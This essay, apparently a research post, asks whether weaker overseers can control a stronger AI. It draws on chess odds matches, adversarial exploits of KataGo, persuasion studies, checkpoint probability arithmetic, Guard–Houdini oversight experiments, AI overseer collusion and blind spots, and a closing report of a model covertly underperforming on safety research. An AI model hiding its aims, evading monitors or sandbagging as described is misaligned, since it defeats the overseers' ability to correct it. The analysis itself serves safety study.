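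An extra rook should be enough to win with correct play. But the five people in Jerusalem who beat Leela at rook odds all played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90 to 92%. The winners simplified into winning endgames, while the losers mostly overlooked something in a complicated position, often after using up their time.

The world's best players do no better in blitz. Between February and December 2025, Leela played 59 games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes plus two seconds a move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players, told viewers he had expected the rook to make more of a difference. Kaufman adds in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that other top-50 players had scored only 4% in 80 blitz games at knight odds, with no wins.

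| Opponent | Missing from Leela's side | Speed | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | Classical | 44% of 8 games |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 88% of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | Blitz | 68% of 14 |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Rook | Blitz | 75% of 59 |
| Jerusalem players, November 2025 | Rook | Classical | 71% of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen, for a knight | Blitz | 41% of 34 |

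The last match came from an open challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to win a 30-game blitz match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in 300 early games, so Kaufman gave the humans an extra second a move. Several grandmasters still failed. Only Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14, after losing on the first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, because it would close the position and make its opponent find a way through.

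A second challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with both of Leela's knights missing and no extra seconds. Kaufman expected that the winner would again need to be about as strong as Xiong.

### What time to think is worth

Whittington, who has been writing chess programs since 1980, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz results prove little because everybody makes silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games.

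At rook odds, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz and 2321 in classical games, a difference of about 600 points. In an ordinary game, a 600-point rating lead gives an expected score of 97%. Kaufman says people are usually estimated to play about 500 points better at classical speed than at blitz, so most of the gap has nothing to do with the odds. The remaining 100 or so may come from the missing rook, since a player who is ahead can use the extra time to check for traps. The estimate is uncertain because the blitz players and the Jerusalem players were different people of very different strength. Leela also kept to blitz speed even in the classical games, and with more time it might have recovered part of the difference.

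The result can depend on as little as one extra second per move. Kaufman reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that the queen-odds version won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with Lichess ratings above 3000, when each side had one minute and no time added per move. He thought that the best players needed one added second per move, or a second minute, to come out ahead.

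This gives overseers a reason to want slow decisions. A rule that makes an AI wait a week before moving money or changing its own code would help them more than it would help the AI, as long as someone uses the week to check the proposed action.

### What still beats the engine

Given enough time, good players do beat Leela. Benjamin, a former United States champion, won his classical match at knight odds with two wins, five draws and one loss, although Leela did better after Kaufman let it examine more positions. From the Jerusalem results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an opponent would need a rating of about 2600 at knight odds, or 2400 at rook odds, for an even match at classical speed. With two knights missing, Leela's performance rating was only 1743, but this is based on just five games, one of them drawn because the computer crashed. Kaufman, who is 78, says he generally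 loses to the queen-odds version in blitz and generally wins slower games.

There is no sharp limit at which skill stops making up for a worse start. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that each further point of material Leela gives up lowers its rating by roughly 70 points, and it offers handicaps as large as a queen and both rooks. By that estimate, starting without those three pieces would lower Leela's rating by about 1,060 points more than starting without a knight. Some people would lose even then, but far more would win.

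People can also aim for a draw. Leela plays as if its opponent is strong enough to have an even chance, so it often accepts an early repetition of moves when the opening goes badly for it. In Kaufman's discussion of the Nakamura match, Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2080, posted three draws at rook odds. He locked the pawns together so that neither side could break through, then moved his king back and forth. Nakamura, who was trying to win, lost seven of his 14 games. An overseer who only has to stay in control would be in Restrepo's position, where a dull, closed game is ideal.

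### Winning without being better at everything

Positions like Restrepo's show a real weakness in how engines evaluate positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes one in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defences. A beginner can see that Black will draw by shuffling the king. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until it searches far enough ahead to reach the draw allowed after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Leela does no better.

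Yet no human can compete with either engine in a normal game. The essay concludes from this that an AI could take control of the future while still being worse than people at some tasks. This is a good answer to anyone who stops worrying after finding one thing that AI does badly. It also weakens the Gap premise's requirement that an AI out-think people in every domain that matters.

An AI's weakness is more reassuring if people can steer the contest towards it. A commenter on the essay explains that Stockfish's developers have mostly left this weakness unfixed because such positions are rare and a fix has not been worth the added complexity. The weaker player can seldom build such a position in an ordinary game. A player who starts a rook ahead has a better chance, and weaker players have beaten strong Go programs by deliberately targeting a known weakness.

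### Where chess misleads

Chess gives the more skilled player fewer ways to use that skill than a real conflict would. Both players see the whole board, nobody can invent a new piece, and pieces can't change sides. titotal lists secrets, new technology and betrayal among the things that would favour the more intelligent side in reality. Turn-taking also protects the slower player, because an engine that has chosen its reply in a second must still wait for its opponent. In a real conflict, an AI that thought much faster than people do could act many times before they responded.

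In chess, both players can also see the handicap from the first move. One of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, and that detecting its deceit would itself be a contest of intelligence. If the AI could hide until it had better resources, people would discover they had an opponent only after losing their initial advantage.

But chess leaves out allies and an off switch, which would help people most. In early 2025 Leela played about 500 games at knight odds without losing one through its play, but it forfeited a game when a Windows update restarted Kaufman's computer. titotal makes the same point with the example of a missile heading for a server farm at 800 km/h, which would be hard to stop by intelligence alone.

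Chess players also have to play the game, whereas an AI that judged itself to be far behind could decline to start a contest and either bargain or wait. Bargaining would suit people well enough, but waiting might not if the AI's position improved in the meantime.

Leela's skill at odds came from practice that an AI attempting a takeover could not get. Its networks trained on hundreds of thousands of games against programs that imitated human players, and by December 2025 the odds programs had played a million more on Lichess. An AI could study how individuals make mistakes, and perhaps rehearse parts of a plan, but it has no record of how societies respond to an attempted takeover. People would lack practice too. Xiong said his many fast games against the queen-odds version helped him win, but nobody has prepared that way for a contest with a hostile AI.

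The largest uncertainty is the size of the AI's handicap. At the start of a chess game, Kaufman values a knight at about three pawns, a rook at about four and a queen at about eight, but no such scale exists for power stations, legal rights or the loyalty of soldiers. titotal's 30% lead in material is no guide, because generals have won battles against much larger advantages. An AI that people could disconnect at any time might start down far more than a queen, while one that already ran the electricity grid might start down only a pawn.

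## Whether a stronger player wins at every turn

An AI trying to take control would probably face a long series of hurdles, any one of which might expose it. It could be better than its overseers at nearly all of them and still fail, because being better on average doesn't mean never making a mistake.

### One slip in a hundred

Suppose that an AI has to pass 100 checks, with a 99% chance of passing each one. If the checks are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, its chance of passing them all is

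0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

Now suppose that a much worse AI succeeds only 1% of the time, but can try 100 times and needs to succeed only once. Its chance is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

The bad AI is more likely to achieve its goal than the good one, because it can still succeed after 99 mistakes, while the good one fails if it makes a single mistake.

A perfect record requires a far bigger capability gap than a very good one. In chess, a player needs a lead of about 800 rating points to score 99%. To have a 99% chance of winning 100 games in a row, ignoring draws, a player needs about a 99.99% chance of winning each one, which takes a lead of about 1,600 points.

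A small advantage can be enough when the winner is whoever wins the most rounds. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,000 rounds, but practically no chance of winning them all. Market competition mostly depends on the total, since a company can lose some customers every day and still grow. Hiding a plan from overseers is more like having to win every round.

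These calculations depend heavily on the checks being independent, and real checks often aren't. For example, 1% of AI systems might have a flaw that every check would catch, while the other 99% have no flaw that any check would catch. A system picked at random would then have a 99% chance of passing each check, as before, but also a 99% chance of passing all 100. The last 99 checks add nothing, because they look for the same flaw as the first. Repeated attempts can be just as redundant. If there is a 1% chance that a lock will open on every try and a 99% chance that it will never open, trying it 100 times is no better than trying it once.

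### Checkpoints, and the attempt that matters

Some people who doubt that AI could end humanity point to the many chances people would have to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to the argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it get hold of weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off, and they could intervene at each of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried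 about AI, mainly about its misuse.

The number of chances people have to stop the AI is of little use without an estimate of how likely each one is to succeed. If people had an even chance of stopping the AI at each of five independent checkpoints, it would get past all five about 3% of the time. If they had only a 10% chance at each, it would get past all five about 59% of the time.

Swoboda and colleagues don't think the checkpoints would work well once a superintelligence existed. It could earn or steal the resources it needed, get weapons by hacking, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do serious damage. Their argument implies that the checkpoints aren't independent, because the ability that gets an AI past one would help it past the rest.

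This is a good objection, but a superintelligence could be far better than people at hacking and persuasion and still sometimes fail at both. Reliable success at every checkpoint requires the strong reading of "at every turn", which the definition of superintelligence doesn't quite imply.

They find the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, because an AI that doesn't exist yet can't outwit anyone. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory paused.

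Another reply is that humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly, a point Swoboda and colleagues make against a different argument. People can't learn from a takeover that has already succeeded. An individual AI may also get only one chance, because people may delete it if they catch it. But developers will build more AI systems, and some of those might also try to take over. AI systems as a group may therefore be able to fail many times, even though humanity can't recover from losing once.

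If an attempt has to pass 100 independent checks, with a 99% chance of passing each, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of five attempts by different systems succeeds. But if overseers can lower the chance of passing each check to 90%, an attempt succeeds only about once in 38,000 times, and the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is less than 3%. Many independent checks can be very strong together even if each is mediocre. An AI that understood this would look for a plan that has to pass only five checks instead of 100.

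The calculation also assumes that nobody learns anything between attempts. If people notice a failed attempt, they can fix whatever let it get as far as it did, but an unnoticed failure sets the AI back little, and it can try again.

### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, far weaker players have repeatedly beaten a superhuman program. Players take turns placing stones, and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an opponent, which they called an adversary, by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. During training, the adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's moves, but had no access to the network's internal settings.

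The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo was set to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which can take more than an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

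Yet the adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. No set of Elo ratings can describe these three players, because the adversary would have to rank above KataGo but below the amateurs, who rank below KataGo.

People can use the ring trick themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. He also beat a KataGo program that had a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

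Professionals had practised with KataGo for years without exploiting this weakness. Wang and colleagues found it by training a program for the purpose, with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This fits Barak and Edelman's picture of humans equipped with AI better than it fits an explanation based on human ingenuity alone.

### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded by starting a tiny share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games in one test against an improved version. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same version at a stronger setting, using a slightly different ring.

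Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each defended program. The results below are for programs that examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 42% |
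| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences did help. Another adversary, trained against the program from the nine rounds, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But Tseng and colleagues always found another attack that worked, usually a new version of the ring, even though a beginner can learn to defend against all of these versions. The newest KataGo network they tested is from May 2024, so the current one may be harder to beat in this way.

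KataGo is still much better than anyone who plays it without such tricks. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a two-stone head start, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He had said beforehand that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. In the first game his estimated chance of winning rose above 99%, but he made a mistake in one corner and lost.

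Shin won the other two games, apparently by ordinary good play. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones, but he had spent months studying KataGo. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he still wasn't confident he could beat it consistently with two stones. So the best player in the world needs a head start against KataGo, while an amateur who knew the right trick could beat an earlier version even after giving it nine stones.

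People who oversee an AI can freeze a copy of it and test it as often as they like, as Wang and colleagues could with KataGo. An AI can't do the same with a government. Pelrine could keep using the same trick because KataGo doesn't learn from one game to the next, but a system that learned from its first defeat might not lose the same way again. Its ability to learn would matter less if the overseers used their one success to switch it off.

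### Does competition remove weaknesses?

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that serious competitors are very hard to exploit. As people get better at a game, they make fewer mistakes that an opponent can punish, and they reach the professional level when they stop making them. An average player can therefore lose to an expert every time, even if each of the expert's moves looks ordinary.

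The essay illustrates this with the team video game Dota 2. It gives an average player a rating of about 2,000 and the best players about 14,000, and supposes that every additional 1,500 points triples a team's odds of winning. The best player's advantage is then

3^(12,000/1,500) = 3^8 = 6,561 to 1.

The essay suggests that the real odds are even more lopsided than 6,561 to 1, because the expert no longer has the weaknesses that an average team could exploit. Even at 6,561 to 1, a player would have about a 98% chance of winning 100 games in a row. A player who is better on average could therefore win nearly every game if the gap in skill is large enough.

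But the essay's own figures don't support its conclusion that an AI would need to be only slightly and consistently better than people. A lead of 1,500 points gives a 75% chance of winning one game, and about one chance in three trillion of winning 100 in a row. A slight advantage could still defeat people if small gains accumulated over time, as the essay also supposes, but the argument would then be more about markets and growth than about outwitting overseers at every checkpoint.

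KataGo is also an awkward example for the essay, because it learned Go by competing in an enormous number of games. But it played those games against itself, and since both sides had the same blind spot, neither ever exploited the mistake. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because changing the type of neural network didn't remove it. Competition removes the errors that competitors know how to exploit, so an AI trained against a wide variety of opponents might have fewer weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying this.

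The same reasoning should worry overseers. Banks, courts and governments have had centuries of practice against human cheats, and have presumably fixed many of the weaknesses those cheats know how to use. They have had very little practice against AI, so they may have blind spots of their own that nobody has yet been able to exploit.

### Persuading people

An AI might outwit its overseers by persuading them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

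| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

These shifts are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

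The AI seems to have won by writing more, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were bad at noticing which claims were false. An overseer could reduce this advantage by limiting how much an AI may write and taking time to check what it writes, much as slow games help people against Leela.

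In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed an unrelated subject, those who talked with an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity gave about 7 pence more. This is a large difference in skill, but giving a few pence to a good cause is very different from handing over a password. Narayanan and Kapoor, who discount such tests because people often donate anyway, would probably want to see people act against their own interests.

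Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. The fading wouldn't hinder an AI that needed someone to press a button that afternoon, but an AI that needed years of support would have to keep persuading people.

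Three of Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments measured changes of opinion on specific policies, and the fourth measured small donations. Outwitting overseers involves much more. The participants had little to lose by changing their minds, and it wasn't their job to be suspicious. Overseers can ask a colleague, look at the system's records, or refuse to discuss the matter. The AI might also have to hide what it was doing and plan for the overseers' response, which a persuasion test doesn't measure. But overseers may talk to the same AI every day for years and come to trust it, and nobody has tested how persuasive it would be then.

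Even the winning AI often failed to persuade. Among people who began by opposing its position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI had the same success with five overseers who opposed its request and decided independently. It would persuade at least one of them about 96% of the time, but all five less than 3% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would therefore be much safer than letting any one of them approve the request alone. But if all five relied on the same briefing, written by the AI, their decisions would no longer be independent, and one misleading claim might persuade them all.

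## When the overseer is itself an AI

AI companies increasingly use one AI to check another. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that earlier OpenAI models supervised training for the first time when OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. An AI overseer could give the human side far more skill than people have, but it could also have its own goals, so the outcome of the contest may depend on which side the overseer takes.

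Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, explain why people will probably need AI to help them supervise other AI systems. The more an AI can do, the harder it is to tell whether it is doing what people intended. Experts already struggle to tell a program's blunders from its brilliant moves in chess and Go, and some systems will act faster and produce more data than anyone can follow.

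One kind of help is a tool, such as a program that learns to imitate people's ratings of an AI's behaviour and then rates far more of it than people could. In early experiments this worked surprisingly well until people stopped supplying new ratings. The AIs in training then found undesirable behaviour that the program still rated highly. The other kind of help is an AI that does the supervising itself. That AI needs supervising too, perhaps by another AI, an arrangement Tallinn and Ngo call recursive supervision.

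### What the job adds to skill

An overseer can be less capable than the AI it checks and still do well, partly because it can have better information. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, which ptd (2026) quotes in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, the models rarely got past monitors that saw the full record of what they had done. The overseer may also have powers the other AI lacks, such as halting a task or examining the other system's internal workings. It also reports to people, who can investigate if it raises an alarm but will usually assume that nothing is wrong if it doesn't.

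Skill, information and access don't give an AI overseer a reason to serve people. Any improvement in its skill strengthens the human side if it has the right goals, but an overseer with the wrong goals may use its information and access to help the AI it was supposed to check.

Suppose that an overseer notices 80% of serious problems, and that there is a 90% chance that it is loyal and reports what it notices. People can then expect to hear about

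0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

of the problems. Making the overseer perfectly observant raises this to 90%, and no amount of further skill raises it any more. A disloyal overseer can also be worse than none, because people who rely on it may have stopped looking for themselves.

### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play games in which one player, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. Nearly every model played both roles against the others and received a separate Elo rating for each role, because a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

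They expected general ability to matter only within a certain range. Below it, a model can't play the game at all, and above it, the model already plays perfectly. They tested this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The models' results roughly fitted the pattern, levelling off once models had found the strategy.

The four main games were more like real oversight. The last column of the table gives the Guard's estimated chance of success when its general rating is 400 points below the Houdini's.

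| Game | The Guard's job | Who gained more from general ability | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player in six who is secretly working against the others | Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that someone has hidden in a program | Houdinis | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards | 9.4% |

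The figure for Debate is about what a judge would get by tossing a coin, so an overseer 400 points behind does badly in all four games. But in three of them, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, cleverer Houdinis were better at writing programs that worked, but their working programs were no more likely to fool the Guard.

These success rates are rough estimates, which Engels and colleagues calculated by assuming that the trends in the ratings continue in straight lines. In the Backdoor Code games that the models played, even the strongest Houdinis won barely half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% seems to depend on models much stronger than those tested. The Houdinis were also told to be deceptive. In Wargames, another AI narrated the story and decided whether the escape had worked, so the game did not directly test whether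 it would work.

### Chains of overseers

People might not have to oversee a much stronger AI directly. A trusted AI could check a slightly stronger one, which would then be trusted to oversee one stronger still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

The Elo formula shows when a chain helps. Suppose that an overseer is 800 points weaker than the AI it checks, but the task favours overseers by 400 points, perhaps because they have better information. It is then effectively 400 points behind, and its chance of success is

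1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) ≈ 9%.

Now split the gap into four steps of 200 points. If each task still favours the overseer by 400, each overseer is effectively 200 points ahead and succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 76%.

If each of the four steps succeeds 76% of the time and the steps are independent, all four succeed about 33% of the time. Without the 400-point advantage, a single overseer succeeds about 1% of the time, while each overseer in a chain of four succeeds 24% of the time and all four succeed only 0.3% of the time.

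| Steps | Gap at each step | All succeed, task favours overseer by 400 | All succeed, no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 400 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 80 | 23% | 0.008% |

Splitting the gap into a chain of smaller steps helps when the overseer has a task advantage, because that advantage applies again at every step. Without it, an overseer has only a 50% chance of success even when there is no gap, so each extra step adds another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case. Too many steps hurt even with the advantage, as in the chain of ten.

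A 33% chance of success is also far too low. To succeed 99% of the time with four steps, the overseers would need their role to give them a task advantage of about 1,240 points instead of 400, which is more than the entire gap in skill.

Real steps may not be independent. Engels and colleagues note that errors could build up along a chain or partly cancel out. They also consider what happens if people have to pass the test again and again, and one failure means losing control for good. If each new generation of AI brings a 5% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control falls to a half after

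log 0.5 / log 0.95 ≈ 13.5 generations,

or less than seven years if a new generation arrives every six months.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Overseers have the advantage mainly in tasks where checking the work is easier than producing it. Barak and Edelman think checking is usually easier, and for some work it clearly is. For example, anyone with a computer can run a program's tests, even if the program took weeks to write.

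AI safety research is a harder case, and chains of overseers probably depend on it. Before people trust the next AI in the chain, someone has to judge whether the work meant to make it safe is any good. Often no quick test can settle this, because the research concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models judge proposals for such research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time.

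The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the other models, including some of the best at general tasks, had scores that were hard to distinguish from guessing. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. But the results give no sign of the rapid progress that AI has made at tasks with checkable answers.

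The researchers could discuss and revise their judgments, whereas each model just read two proposals and gave the probability that each would win. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on the judgments they were confident about. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also counts the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model with better judgment would lose marks where it disagreed with them. Nobody has carried out the projects to see which would have worked.

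Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. It therefore seems to have done worse than chance when both addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in those cases models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. A consistent mistake like this may be easier to train away than a general lack of judgment, and the researchers think future models could close the gap.

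AI also seems to be worse than people at producing research ideas. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write proposals from research published up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of these with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals were similar to the published work in broad direction but far behind it on concrete approaches.

The two tests are too different to show whether it is easier for AI to judge research or to propose it. But models trail people at both, so we can't assume the 400-point advantage holds where the work is hardest to test.

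An AI may also learn to produce whatever its checker rates highly. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing high scores from an AI grader, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but the same problem arises with programs that imitate human ratings. A check can become much less reliable once an AI has trained against it.

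### Why more agents may do less checking

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that adding more AI overseers to catch what one misses can fail even when every AI involved is cooperative and well trained.

They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while costing no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the models had to choose how much safety to give up. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

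Teams that used Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the same model did working alone. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So we can't reliably predict how a model will behave in one kind of team from how it behaves alone or in another kind of team.

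Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the harm if they did notice. Across the models, a single agent's safety score on the sepsis task was 24 points higher than a team's. The gap shrank to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news task. The analysis also relied on an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label this behaviour from the agents' transcripts.

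A little arithmetic shows how nine agents can check less than one. Suppose that an agent working alone has a 30% chance of running an important test. If nine agents each kept that habit and acted independently, at least one would run the test

1 − 0.7^9 ≈ 96%

of the time. But if each agent assumes that another will do it and its own chance falls to 3%, the figure is

1 − 0.97^9 ≈ 24%,

which is lower than for one agent alone.

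Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This worked on most models, though only partly for Opus 4.6 on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

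An organisation that takes this advice will also rely more on the agent it puts in charge. That is worthwhile if the danger is neglect, but risky if the agent might have goals of its own.

### Would AI overseers side with other AIs?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to cooperate with one another and leave humans out, and Karnofsky assumed the same when he calculated what a large population of AIs could do. Kraus thinks many AIs might want to prevent a takeover. Nobody has direct evidence of how systems capable of taking control would behave, so the dispute is mostly about what an AI overseer would gain by siding with the AIs it oversees.

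Being an AI is not in itself a reason to help other AIs, just as being human doesn't stop police officers from policing other humans. Shared goals could be a reason, depending on what they are. Two AIs that both want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible are allies, because either one's success serves both. But if each AI wants the highest score for itself, they may be rivals despite having the same kind of goal, and one might report the other for a reward.

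People can try to use this rivalry through a method called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who wins. One AI's reward is the other's loss, so in theory each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead work together to deceive the judge. AIs that cared only about winning the debate would have little reason to do this, but rewarding an AI for winning doesn't guarantee that it will care only about winning.

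Tallinn and Ngo would rather build overseers with nothing to gain from a takeover. They propose AI delegates that do what a person has asked within the limits of the task and have no lasting goals outside it. Such an overseer would have as little reason to join a revolt as to start one. But Tallinn and Ngo acknowledge that it is hard to be sure training has produced such a system. Suppose an AI learns to follow instructions in an environment full of traps that could disable it. It may learn to avoid the traps only because they would stop it from doing its task, or it may come to value its own survival. Either way, it would behave almost identically in training.

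Shared training can also make an overseer fail even if it isn't disloyal. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", AI models trained to explain what is happening inside another model. The researchers built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle was good at spotting the other model's fixation but often missed the one it had inherited. The same happened with 20 models that each had a secret word.

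The overseers in that experiment presumably failed to notice flaws that were normal for them, much as both sides in KataGo's practice games had the same blind spot. They weren't protecting anybody. But for the people relying on an overseer, the result is the same whether it fails to notice a flaw or decides to hide it. A chain of overseers is especially vulnerable, because developers may build each new model partly from the last and pass the same flaw along.

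An episode at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell what an AI is doing, let alone why. In a post that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company's researchers reported that Astra did worse at some coding tasks when they were presented as safety research. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist, compared with about 16% when matching tasks were presented as AI capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the problem as misalignment in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it.

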